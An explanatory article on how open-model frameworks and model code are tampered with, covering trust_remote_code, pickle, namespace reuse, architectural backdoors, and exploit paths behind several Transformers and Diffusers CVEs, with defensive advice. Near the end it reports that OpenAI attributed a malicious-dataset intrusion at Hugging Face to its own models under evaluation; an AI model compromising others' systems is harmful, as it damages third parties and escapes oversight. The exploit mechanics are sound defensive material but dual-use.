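# Security of machine-learning frameworks and model code: how they are tampered with and how to check them

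## What runs when a model is loaded

A machine-learning framework is software that loads trained models and carries out their calculations. PyTorch and Transformers are widely used examples. Model code is a much shorter program that describes one kind of model, specifying its layers and how data passes from one to the next. An open model is one whose developer publishes the trained numbers for others to run. Anyone who installs one needs both the framework and the model code, because the numbers do nothing by themselves. An attacker who alters either can take over the computer running the model, or change only the model's answers.

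A model's weights and the code that reads them rarely come from the same place. A research team publishes the weights, while people outside that team maintain most of the code. A single line of Python downloads whatever is missing and runs all the code.

### The parts of a small model

SmolLM2-135M is a language model small enough to run on a laptop. Its developer, Hugging Face, also maintains the Transformers library and runs a model hub, a site that hosts model repositories for download. According to the model's page on the hub, *SmolLM2*, the company trained it on 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with 64 GPUs.

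That training produced the model's weights, the numbers a model learns. SmolLM2-135M has about 134.5 million of them. A printed layer list in Weights & Biases' *BaselineHF:v16* shows a table of 49,152 rows by 576 columns, with one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, followed by thirty identically structured layers of about 3.5 million numbers each. Within each layer, four matrices are used for attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, and three more process each token separately.

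The architecture definition is the code, or for some models a stored graph, that specifies these layers and how they connect. For SmolLM2 it is a Python class called `LlamaForCausalLM`, after Meta's Llama models, which share the design. The class does not fix the sizes, which come from a configuration file that ships with the model and also contains the name of its architecture. The configuration file of a fine-tuned copy of SmolLM2-135M on Hugging Face specifies 30 layers, a width of 576 and 9 attention heads of width 64.

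At two bytes per number, the model's weights take up 269 megabytes. In *SmolLM_135M_GRPO*, a retrained copy of the model's predecessor, the hub user NeoCodes-dev published a weights file of that size and a 750-byte configuration file. Despite its small size, the configuration file matters to security because it determines which code the library loads.

The Transformers framework defines the `LlamaForCausalLM` class, and the PyTorch framework does the arithmetic that the class specifies. PyTorch relies on kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one layer operation on a processor, usually a GPU.

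The user first has to install all this software. The model's page begins with the command `pip install transformers`, which downloads the library from a package index, a server that distributes installable packages. The main index for Python is PyPI, but organisations can run their own. IBM's *transformers-5.1.0 metadata and description*, for example, is an entry in an index that carries Transformers for the company's Power processors. The same command also installs the library's dependencies, which are often written by people the user has never heard of. These are the packages that Transformers needs, such as the one that splits text into tokens.

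### One load call, step by step

Before a program can load a model with `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("HuggingFaceTB/SmolLM2-135M")`, it must import Transformers. That import runs files installed from the package index and written by Hugging Face and outside contributors.

The call first runs library code that downloads the model's configuration file, `config.json`, from the hub. Whoever controls the model's repository, in this case a team at Hugging Face, writes this file. It is in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and nothing in it executes.

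Next the library chooses a class. According to Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, it uses the `model_type` entry in the configuration to find a configuration class, then uses that class and the task the user asked for to find a model class. SmolLM2's `model_type` is `llama`, so the library chooses `LlamaForCausalLM`. The lookup exists so that users don't have to know the class name, according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*. It also means that the publisher of the configuration picks the code, and the user supplies only the name of a repository.

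Then Python imports the file that contains the class. Importing a Python file executes it from top to bottom, so any command at the top level of the file runs before any of the model's layers exist. SmolLM2's file is already on disk as part of the installed Transformers package. Other models come with custom model code, Python files in the model's own repository. The library downloads and imports these files at this point, but only if the user has set the trust flag, `trust_remote_code=True`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that such files then run with the same privileges as any other local Python process. They can read what the user can read and open network connections. The load call on SmolLM2's page does not set the flag.

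Once the class is in memory, the library runs its construction code, which reads the sizes from the configuration and creates thirty layers of the right shapes. Hugging Face's *Loading models* calls the result a skeleton. In the simplest case, the skeleton starts out filled with random numbers. A memory-saving variant records only the shapes and reserves no space for the weights until they are loaded. Whoever defined the architecture wrote the construction code, whether that is a contributor to Transformers or a stranger who published a repository.

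The loader next copies the weights into the skeleton, matching them by name. For example, it puts the file's entry `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` into the skeleton parameter of the same name. For a Llama-type model this is close to a plain copy, but for other designs the loader transforms the weights as it loads them. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* describes this for Mixtral, a model in which eight parallel sub-networks, or experts, share the work. The file stores each expert's matrices separately, and the loader stacks them and joins two sets into one large block. If the file has no entry for a parameter, the loader gives it a fresh starting value and logs the mismatch. A fingerprint of the weights file therefore identifies the loader's input but doesn't verify the weights in the loaded model.

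Hugging Face's training team produced SmolLM2's weights with nanotron, but a different framework, Transformers, now reads them. Only names, shapes and a shared understanding of the design connect the weights to the Llama class in Transformers. Any other code that follows the same conventions can also use the weights, even if it deviates slightly.

The first input on the model's page is the text "Gravity is". A tokenizer turns the text into token numbers, using code from the package index and a vocabulary from the model's repository. The class's `forward` method looks up a row of 576 values for each token, passes the rows through the thirty layers and outputs a score for each of the 49,152 tokens. A generation routine in Transformers picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

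PyTorch translates each of these operations into kernels, and which kernels run depends on the machine. *Transformers v5* (2025), Hugging Face's announcement of the current major version of its Transformers library, describes packaging specialised kernels so that the library uses them automatically wherever hardware and software permit. Each model's own file keeps a plain version of attention, while faster versions are in a shared interface. The same load call may therefore run different low-level code, written by different people, on a laptop and on a GPU server.

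### Why code and weights travel separately

Hugging Face's *LLM Course* shows that saving a standard Transformers model writes two files, `config.json` and `model.safetensors`. Neither contains the architecture definition. There is little reason to include it, because so many models share the same architecture. When version 5 was released in December 2025, Hugging Face counted more than 400 architectures in the library and more than 750,000 compatible checkpoints (sets of weights) on its hub, an average of nearly 1,900 per architecture. If every repository carried its own copy of the Llama code, each copy would need to be corrected separately, but with a shared library, users get the correction when they upgrade. A malicious change to the library would spread in the same way, and people were then installing Transformers more than 3 million times a day.

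The separation also lets other software run the same weights. SmolLM2's page has instructions for vLLM and SGLang, which serve models to many users at once. Both can take model definitions from Transformers, and Hugging Face's *Transformers* describes the library as the shared source of definitions for many such tools.

A settings file cannot describe a new design, such as a different way of encoding the position of each word, because no installed class has a setting for it. The weights are then useless to anyone who lacks the matching code. Siddiq and colleagues give this as the reason why developers ship Python along with their weights, since every user would otherwise have to re-implement the architecture by hand. Hugging Face has been adding one to three new models to the library each week, but a developer who wants people to use a model on the day of release may not want to wait. About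 1.7 per cent of the repositories on Hugging Face's hub contain custom model code, including those of some well-known models. DeepSeek-R1's repository, for instance, includes a Python file that extends the library's configuration class.

The code for an architecture can therefore be part of a library, as SmolLM2's is in Transformers, and more than one library can implement the same architecture. ggml-org's *SmolLM2 135M GGUF* is the same model in a file format for llama.cpp, a separate program with its own C++ implementation of the Llama design. Someone who runs that version depends on llama.cpp's developers, and would learn nothing about the C++ code by inspecting the Python class in Transformers.

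Model code can also be stored in the model's repository as Python. The publisher uploads a modelling file and a configuration class, and adds an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` that points the library to them. Hugging Face's guide uses the example of an image classifier whose modelling file imports its layers from timm, a separate package of vision models, so someone who read only that file would miss most of the code that runs.

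Finally, the architecture can be stored as a graph, in a file that lists the operations for a runtime program to carry out in order and usually includes the weights. TensorFlow's SavedModel format works this way, as does the `.pte` format of ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for phones and other small devices. Software Mansion's *SMOLLM2_1_135M* points to a SmolLM2 file in `.pte` format. The user has no Python class to read and needs a tool that displays the graph. The file's capabilities depend on the operations that the runtime offers.

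### The attacker's two aims

Tampering with any of this code can serve two aims. One is to run commands on the machine to steal passwords and access keys, copy private data, or install a program that lets the attacker return. In that case the model is only the means of delivery and may work perfectly. The other aim is to change what the model computes, so that a filter passes a message it should block or a coding assistant suggests an unsafe line. An example is an architectural backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker writes into the architecture definition.

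Stealing a password means opening a file and sending data somewhere, and the operating system can record both. A changed computation may consist only of additions and multiplications among billions of others, with no file opened and no connection made. Someone who can run commands inside the Python process can also rewrite the model in memory, but altering a graph of pure arithmetic changes the model's answers without giving the attacker any access to the machine.

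### Unsafe weight files and unsafe model code

Loading a model can execute commands in two separate ways, which discussions of model security often conflate. The older way uses the weights file. PyTorch traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in method for writing objects to disk. A pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows whatever instructions it finds while reading the file. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier discoveries of pickle-based models that stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider types commands. Opening what looked like a file of numbers was enough to trigger these attacks.

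Unlike saved model files, custom model code is ordinary Python source that anyone can read on the hub. It runs because the library imports it after the user has set the trust flag. PickleScan and similar scanners mainly examine saved model files, so they do little to check this code. When Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan and three similar tools over the repositories they had collected, the scanners reported nothing in the code that a load call would reach.

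Hugging Face created the safetensors format as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header in JSON and then raw numbers to the end of the file, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from the header of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The entry contains a name (`h.10.ln_1.weight`), a four-byte number type, a length of 768, and the positions in the data where those 3,072 bytes start and stop. No field holds anything for the loading program to execute. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the format as the default on the hub.

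That guarantee covers only the weights file. A repository can hold its weights in safetensors and its architecture in Python, and if the trust flag is set, the load call runs that Python, so an attacker can still run commands. The format does not protect the computation either. The safetensors library does not check the values it reads, so it will load harmful weights, and the code that interprets the weights is outside the file. The configuration also affects the computation. For example, SmolLM2's configuration sets `rope_theta`, which governs how the model represents word positions, to 100,000, and editing that number changes the model's outputs without changing the weights.

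Checking an installation therefore means establishing which files were present. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a file. Pinning means fixing an exact version, commit (a recorded state of a repository) or hash, so that an installation does not pick up later upstream changes.

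For custom models, Hugging Face recommends pinning the repository to a commit, because the publisher can otherwise change the code between loads. The pin covers only the files in that repository. Pinning SmolLM2, for example, fixes its configuration and weights, but the Llama class that builds the model from them can still change when the user upgrades Transformers.

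## Deciding whether to run a model's own code

SmolLM2 loads without the trust flag because Transformers already contains its class. When a model's repository has its own Python files, the user has to decide before the first load whether to let them run. The user can read the repository's file list and configuration in a web browser without running any of its code.

### Signs of custom model code

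Siddiq and colleagues used a simple rule to search more than two million repositories for custom model code. They selected a repository if it had the tag `custom_code`, contained a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, or contained a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. A user can apply the same rule by eye to a single repository's file list.

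These signs show that code exists, but not that a load call will run it. To find out whether it will, a user can check the `auto_map` entry in `config.json`. Each line pairs a class that the user calls, such as `AutoModelForImageClassification`, with a class in a Python file. Hugging Face's guide to custom models also shows a longer form, in which the second part of the pair starts with a repository name and two hyphens. The library then fetches the code from that repository, which may not be the one the user is looking at. A tokenizer can have its own `auto_map` in `tokenizer_config.json`.

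Some models have an `auto_map` entry they don't need, because the Transformers library already has a class for their type. With `trust_remote_code=False`, the library uses its own class if it has one and otherwise stops with an error (Hugging Face, 2021). With `trust_remote_code=True`, the repository's class normally takes precedence even if the library has an equivalent. Someone who turns the flag on in every call out of habit may therefore be running a stranger's code instead of the library's, for no benefit.

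DeepSeek-R1 can probably load without running the code in its repository. That repository contains a Python class called `DeepseekV3Config`, and Hugging Face's list of built-in architectures now includes a class with the same name. The first step with such a model is to try loading it with `trust_remote_code` turned off.

### What the trust flag permits

The flag is off by default, and Hugging Face advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. Once the flag is on, no setting limits what the code can do, for example by letting the files define layers but not open a network connection. With the flag off, custom code should not run, although flaws in loading software have sometimes let it run, as the next section describes.

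A model's own code runs with the privileges of whoever started Python. On a laptop that is the user's account, and on a server it is the service's account, which often has access to cloud storage. The code can also reach the user's access token for the model hub, which the library's login command stores in the home directory. An attacker who steals that token may be able to publish under the victim's name. Siddiq and colleagues include this in their threat model, where an attacker uses a hijacked account to upload altered code to a popular repository whose download count and verified badge still look reassuring.

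Some developers misunderstand the flag. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 forum posts, GitHub issues, code proposals and similar discussions about it. Some people thought that it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others thought that choosing a `revision` also granted trust, or that granting trust also chose a revision. The `revision` setting only selects a version of the repository, while the flag only allows the repository's code to run. The researchers found the posts by searching for the names of such flags, so their counts cannot show how common these mistakes are among developers. The two people who sorted the posts for relevance also agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement).

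Turning the flag on for one model can also affect models loaded later in the same process. The developer Isotr0py (2025) reported on GitHub that loading gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct with the flag on had replaced the library's own Qwen2 class in memory. Other Qwen2 models loaded afterward then used the custom class, even with the flag off. Isotr0py proposed a change to protect the library's classes. Loading each model in its own process avoids the problem even if the installed version lacks that change.

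### What is in published model code

Siddiq and colleagues collected repositories from five hubs. Those with custom code held 128,487 Python files in total, many of them leftover scripts unrelated to loading. The researchers started from the files that a load call opens, traced which functions and files those could reach, and kept 67,009 files, or about 52 per cent.

They then ran four tools over the remaining files. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL read source code without running it and report patterns that often lead to security problems. YARA searches for text and byte sequences associated with known malware. For each tool, the last four columns of the table give the share of repositories with custom code in which it reported something.

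| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | none | 75.00% |
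| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | none | 11.53% |

Most of these reports concern weak coding. On Hugging Face, 78 per cent of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition is false. Bandit flags them because Python can run in a mode that skips them. Another 11 per cent were supposed hard-coded passwords. Bandit detects these partly by variable name, and "token" is one of the words it searches for, so ordinary tokenizer code probably accounts for many of them. The researchers cite an earlier result that about 91 per cent of Bandit's reports were correct, but a correct report of an `assert` does not indicate an attack.

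CodeQL's alerts on Hugging Face were even more concentrated, with 98 per cent coming from a single rule about comparing secrets in a way that leaks information through timing. The word "token" may have caused these alerts too, though the researchers did not test that.

Siddiq and colleagues consider Semgrep's findings more serious, and some of them are. About a third of the matches on Hugging Face involved pickle in PyTorch code, and about a tenth involved `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. An outsider who controls the input to either could run commands. However, the most frequent rule flagged the use of NumPy, a numerical library, inside PyTorch modules, which mainly affects efficiency and portability.

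YARA came closest to a search for deliberate attacks, and it found little. On Hugging Face, 83 per cent of its matches were for a file format used in 3D design. The next most common matches were for checks for virtual machines, at about 4 per cent each. Malware makes such checks to avoid running where an analyst is watching, but legitimate programs make them too. The evidence supports only the description in the paper's results section, which calls these matches indicators without confirmed malicious behaviour. The paper's conclusion goes further and calls them malicious code.

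None of this proves that the code is harmless. The tools look for known patterns, and a Python program can choose what to import while it runs, so its imports can't be reliably traced in advance. Siddiq and colleagues also cite a separate, earlier investigation that identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts on hubs. Both a clean scan and a long list of warnings are weak evidence of whether the code is malicious.

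The hub's own scanners provide less assurance than their badges suggest. Hugging Face runs PickleScan, the antivirus program ClamAV, a search for leaked passwords and two outside scanners on every upload. PickleScan does not check Python source, and ClamAV recognises only malware that has already been catalogued. An "ok" next to a modelling file means only that none of the scanners flagged it. A verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but does not involve an audit of its code.

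The other hubs offered less protection in an October 2025 comparison. The researchers found no documented malware scanning on OpenCSG, ModelScope or PyTorch Hub. OpenMMLab relied on its maintainers to review every contribution before accepting it. No hub isolated custom code during loading.

### Why a name does not identify a model

A load call identifies a model by an account name and a model name, but the owner of the account name can change. After an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), by researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, demonstrated this.

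Researchers looked through the models that Google's Vertex AI service offered for deployment and found several whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names, created a model with the same name as the original and hid a reverse shell in it. Vertex AI still listed the model as verified. When the service deployed it, the researchers gained access to the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

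If a company deletes its Hugging Face account, programs that load its models fail with an error until someone takes over the old name. The danger is harder to notice when the company first transfers its models to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. If the company later deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload a model under the original model name. The redirect then stops, and the same programs download the attacker's version without interruption.

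Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim, sometimes in default settings or example notebooks. After their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocked their deployment. When they published in September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the wider risk remained.

Pinning to a commit deals with this problem well. The hub stores repositories in Git, a version-control system that computes each commit's hash from its files and history. A new owner can copy the old name but cannot in practice put different files under the old hash, so a pinned call fails if the commit is missing. The `revision` setting also accepts branches and tags, but whoever controls the repository can point them at different commits. The default is a branch called `main`.

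A pinned model can still load unpinned code. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model and publishes the new weights with an `auto_map` entry that points to the original developer's repository for the code. Setting `revision` fixes the weights, the configuration and the reference to the developer's repository, but the code in that repository can still change. A separate setting, `code_revision`, controls the code's version, and Hugging Face gives its default as `main`, the same as for `revision`. If the user leaves `code_revision` at that default, anyone who takes over the developer's repository can run commands on the user's machine without changing the fine-tuned model's repository.

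vLLM's loader likewise has separate `revision` and `code_revision` settings, both empty by default, so pinning one there leaves the other open. A Transformers call accepts only one `code_revision`. If the configuration takes code from two outside repositories, one hash cannot pin both.

It is easy to leave two more gaps when pinning a model. A script usually loads the tokenizer or image processor in a separate call, which needs its own `revision`. Custom code can also download more files while it runs, and pinning the repository that contains the code does not pin those files. Siddiq and colleagues found 3,803 cases on Hugging Face of code that downloaded something from the hub in a way Bandit flags as unsafe, which generally means without a fixed version.

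### The choices and their costs

The library's own implementation is the best choice where one exists. Many others run the same code, and library upgrades fix its flaws. The main drawback is compatibility. Developers in the discussions often reported failures because a model needed a different version of Transformers from the one they had installed, and upgrading can cause problems for other models on the same machine. The library may not yet include a new architecture. Where it does, its version may give slightly different outputs from the publisher's, so it is worth comparing the two on a few inputs.

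If the library has no suitable class, the user can read the repository's code and pin it to the commit they read. They have to read the code again for every update, and what they catch depends on their expertise. Someone who knows Python can usually spot a command that opens a password file, but a harmful change to the arithmetic is much harder to recognise. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change, designed to pass a routine inspection.

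Copying the code into one's own project removes the dependence on the hub. The program imports the copied class and loads the weights through it, with the trust flag off. Hugging Face's guide explains how to register such a class with the library, which then uses it instead of the repository's version even if someone turns the flag on. For production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying the whole repository to storage that the organisation controls, after scanning and checking it. Copied code needs maintenance, because it no longer receives the publisher's corrections automatically and a new version of Transformers may break it.

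Converting the model puts it in a format, such as llama.cpp's, that another program can run without the publisher's Python. That program must already support the model's architecture, and the conversion can change the model's outputs. The converter may also have to run the original code once, which should be done on an isolated machine. Later loads don't run that Python, but the converted model can still contain a harmful computation, since a stored graph contains whatever operations the original code specified.

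Declining the model takes the least effort. Fewer than one in fifty repositories on Hugging Face contain custom code, so another model will often do. Sometimes the user has no choice. Developers in the discussions described leaderboards that forbid the flag and managed hosting services that restrict outside code.

### One decision, from file list to load call

The image classifier in Hugging Face's guide to custom models is on the hub as `sgugger/custom-resnet50d`. Its repository contains weights, a configuration and the Python code for the configuration and model classes. The file names suggest custom code, and the `auto_map` entry confirms it. The user should also check whether any value in that entry contains two hyphens, which would mean the code to review is in another repository.

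The next question is whether the library can load the model without its custom code. Transformers has a built-in ResNet, the family of image models this classifier belongs to. The guide's custom class uses the same type name, `resnet`, although the guide tells developers to choose a name that no existing model has. With the flag off, the library could therefore build its own ResNet, fail to match the names in the weights file and fill in the missing weights with newly initialized values. The load would finish with a warning in the log, but the classifier's predictions would be worthless. A successful load with the flag off is a good sign only if the log reports no missing weights.

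A user who needs only the classifier has a simpler option, which is to load `resnet50d` directly from timm and not use this repository. The guide's weights came from timm, which also supplies the layers, and the custom code requires timm anyway.

But if the user's program relies on the Transformers interface, the user picks a commit from the repository's history and reads the Python files at that commit. If they match the guide, this takes a few minutes. The configuration file defines one class, which stores settings and rejects two kinds of invalid value. The modelling file imports PyTorch, Transformers and timm, builds the network from timm's parts, and returns the scores, and also a measure of error if the user supplies correct labels. Neither file needs to open other files, start a program or contact a server, so a line that did any of these would be a reason to stop.

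Hugging Face's loading guide pins this model to a commit whose hash begins with `ed94a7c6`. If that is the commit the user has reviewed, the call is:

```py
model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d",
    revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

Here a single `revision` covers the weights, configuration and code if all three are in the same repository. If the `auto_map` entry pointed to another repository, the call would also need `code_revision`, set to a reviewed commit of that repository. The commit hash does not cover timm, whose version depends on what the user installed. When the publisher adds a newer commit, the user can read what changed before updating the hash.

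## When model code runs without permission

With the trust flag off, a load call should build a model only from classes in the installed library. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly got code from a model's repository to run anyway. They usually started from the configuration file, which looks like plain data.

### How a settings file can select code

JSON does not execute, but a program can read a name from it and import the code with that name. *Free Hugs*, an article from the security company Checkmarx, gives the example of a configuration that names a tokenizer class, `SomeTokenizer`, in a file called `exploit.py`. The class doesn't exist, but Python runs the file on import, before it looks for the class, so the load can do harm even though it ends in an error.

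That example needs the trust flag to be on. Checkmarx points out that Python treats the string `"False"` as true. A program that reads the setting from a text file without converting it to a Boolean can therefore turn the flag on when the user wrote `False`.

The flag has no effect unless the code checks it. A loading library imports files in several places, and each check protects only the later imports on the same code path. If a developer adds another path and forgets the check, files imported on that path run regardless of the user's choice. A check can also examine one version of a repository while the import uses another, an error called time-of-check to time-of-use.

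Most of the flaws below have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a CVSS score, which rates their severity from 0 to 10.

### A configuration field that fetched a kernel

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers that an attacker could exploit by adding one line to `config.json`.

Transformers 4.50.0 and later can download alternative attention kernels from the hub. To request one, the user gives a repository name (`owner/name`) instead of the name of a built-in attention method. A separate package, `kernels`, then downloads the repository and imports it as Python, which immediately runs its code.

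Only the user was supposed to make that choice. But when Transformers reads a configuration file, it sets a few known fields and then copies every remaining field onto an object in memory. One attribute of that object, `_attn_implementation_internal`, holds the chosen attention method. The leading underscore marks it as private, but Python does not enforce this convention. A publisher could set that field in `config.json` to the name of a kernel repository. The library copied the value and recognised the `owner/name` form, and its kernel loader downloaded and imported the repository without checking the trust flag.

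Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of this. When the library read a configuration, it replaced the public field `attn_implementation` with the caller's own value, and when it saved one, it removed the internal field. But it did not remove the internal field when reading a configuration, which was when removal was needed.

Pluto Security traces the vulnerable code path to version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, and its fix to version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the code change that opened the path, and because the library could not load kernels from the hub before 4.50.0. Both sources give 5.3.0 as the first fixed version.

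The attack also requires the `kernels` package, which `pip install transformers` does not install. Users get it by installing `transformers[kernels]`, `transformers[all]`, or the package itself.

After the fix, Transformers no longer copies `_attn_implementation_internal`, or a similar field for experts, from a configuration file, and the kernel loader requires the trust flag for any repository outside `kernels-community`, an official organisation on the hub. Pluto Security objects that a list of forbidden fields covers only the ones developers have thought of, and would prefer a list of permitted fields. The trust flag requirement partly addresses this objection, because loading a kernel from outside `kernels-community` would still need the user's consent even if its name came from somewhere other than the forbidden fields.

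The most widely repeated figure about this flaw is Pluto Security's count of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions while the flaw was open. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* applies that figure to vulnerable versions with `kernels` installed, but Pluto Security counted downloads whether or not `kernels` was installed. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than one per cent as many. Neither figure is a count of people, since an automated build can download the same package many times a day. The figures also don't show how often both packages were on one machine, or whether anyone there loaded a malicious model.

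Pluto Security argues, plausibly, that the extra condition concentrated the risk on valuable targets, because GPU servers are the most likely to have `kernels` installed. It also claims that every GPU-accelerated setup installs the package by default, which is hard to reconcile with the package's low download count.

The company submitted the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.6, and Hugging Face lowered the score to 7.8. The maintainers released a fix less than two weeks after the report, but the CVE entry appeared only on 24 May, 81 days later. Until then, the public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a security problem among routine kernel fixes, without describing it or giving its severity. In late May, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads. An organisation that upgrades only after a vulnerability alert would have had no reason to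 upgrade for most of the spring.

Pluto Security reports no attack that used the flaw. As a real-world comparison, it cites `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a malicious repository that recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. But victims of that repository had to run a script themselves.

A second Transformers flaw let a model's configuration override the user's trust setting. LightGlue is a model that matches points between two images, and its configuration can contain a nested configuration for another model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library loaded this nested configuration using the `trust_remote_code` value in an untrusted repository's `config.json` instead of the caller's value, so a user who had passed `False` could still run the publisher's Python. Users who didn't intend to load LightGlue could also be exposed, because the configuration also determines which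 architecture the library builds. The entry lists version 5.2.0, and version 5.5.0 contains the fix. OSV gives a severity of 7.7, while Securitricks' *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) showed 9.6 in June.

### Checks that missed the imported file

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, assembles components such as a tokenizer and an image decoder into a pipeline. A repository can supply its own Python file for the pipeline. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran described a group of flaws that let these files run even when the trust flag is off.

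Loading from the hub had two stages. First, the `download` function read the configuration, looked for custom code, and stopped with an error if it found any while the flag was off. Then the main loading function read the configuration again from disk, worked out which Python file to use, and imported it. The second stage did not repeat the check, so any file that only the second stage recognised as custom code would run even with the flag off.

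To exploit CVE-2026-44827, an attacker only had to name a file `None.py`, with no change to the repository's configuration. If the user did not ask for a custom pipeline, the variable holding its name had Python's empty value, `None`. The first stage did not build a filename from an empty value, so it did not detect the file. The second stage added `.py` to the value and looked for `None.py`. That file could define a working copy of an ordinary pipeline alongside the attacker's commands, so the user would still get normal images.

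The `None.py` attack worked only when the user had not requested a custom pipeline. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) therefore defines the affected users too narrowly, as those who load custom pipelines.

CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and each request took the newest version on the main branch. If the publisher changed the configuration between the requests, the check examined the old version and the import used the new one. Zaban and Shani measured about 0.3 seconds between the requests. An attacker could not expect to time a change to reach one chosen victim, but could repeatedly add and withdraw a malicious change in a popular repository and affect a small share of its downloads. The attack works only on a first or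 forced download. Pinning the repository to a commit hash should prevent it, because both requests then fetch from the same version.

The GitHub user Vancir reported the remaining cases, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loads a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another, and the check looks for the pipeline in the first repository's file list. In another, the model is in a local folder and the pipeline is on the hub, so the loader never calls `download` and the check doesn't run. The last case needs only a local folder whose `model_index.json` refers to a custom component file.

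If an organisation copied a Diffusers repository to its own storage without reviewing it and relied on the flag to block any code inside, it had no protection from that code.

Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, released at the end of April 2026, fixes all of these flaws. It moves the check to the point where the library imports a file, so every loading path goes through it. The maintainers advise anyone who cannot upgrade to load only from audited sources, including local folders, and to avoid loading a custom pipeline from a second repository.

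The official scores are 8.8 for `None.py` and for Vancir's cases, both in Diffusers, and 7.5 for the timing flaw. The kernel flaw in Transformers scores 7.8. The published ratings for CVE-2026-4372 and OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) differ only in that the Diffusers entry treats the attack as coming over the network and the Transformers entry treats it as local. In both, a user loads an attacker's repository and the attacker's code runs with that user's privileges. The one-point difference is therefore misleading, and a better guide to urgency is whether the vulnerable package is installed and the preconditions hold.

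Zaban and Shani also reported a related timing flaw in Transformers, which affects users who have turned on the trust flag. The library records the configuration's commit when it reads it, but some loading functions don't pass that commit on when they fetch the Python code, so they get the newest version, which may differ from the one the user reviewed. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file, then runs the file. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. Setting `code_revision` as well as `revision` pins the code to a specific version.

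Zaban and Shani compare their findings with the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which were being evaluated with reduced safeguards. The attack shows that repository content can compromise a well-staffed company. However, it used the dataset system, so it is not evidence that anyone exploited the Diffusers flaws.

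### Files written before consent

CVE-2026-80047 is a flaw in how Transformers handles repositories that supply their own text-generation code in a file called `custom_generate/generate.py`. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre in the United States, explains that the library copies this file to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user declines, the library does not run the file but leaves it in a folder of cached modules.

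The file can cause harm only if something else imports it later. CERT/CC suggests that when people reuse a cache, the library might serve the old file during a load the user trusts, but it does not describe a demonstration of this. The severity score of 7.8 is based on a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fits that later execution much better than the presence of the unwanted file.

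Sources disagree on which versions are affected. CERT/CC's note of 1 September 2026 gave 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, while OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) and CERT/CC's machine-readable version of the note give 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. The upper limit may only be the newest release examined, so later releases may also be affected. The note listed no patch and no statement from Hugging Face. CERT/CC advises against calling the function on untrusted repositories and recommends clearing unexpected files from the cache.

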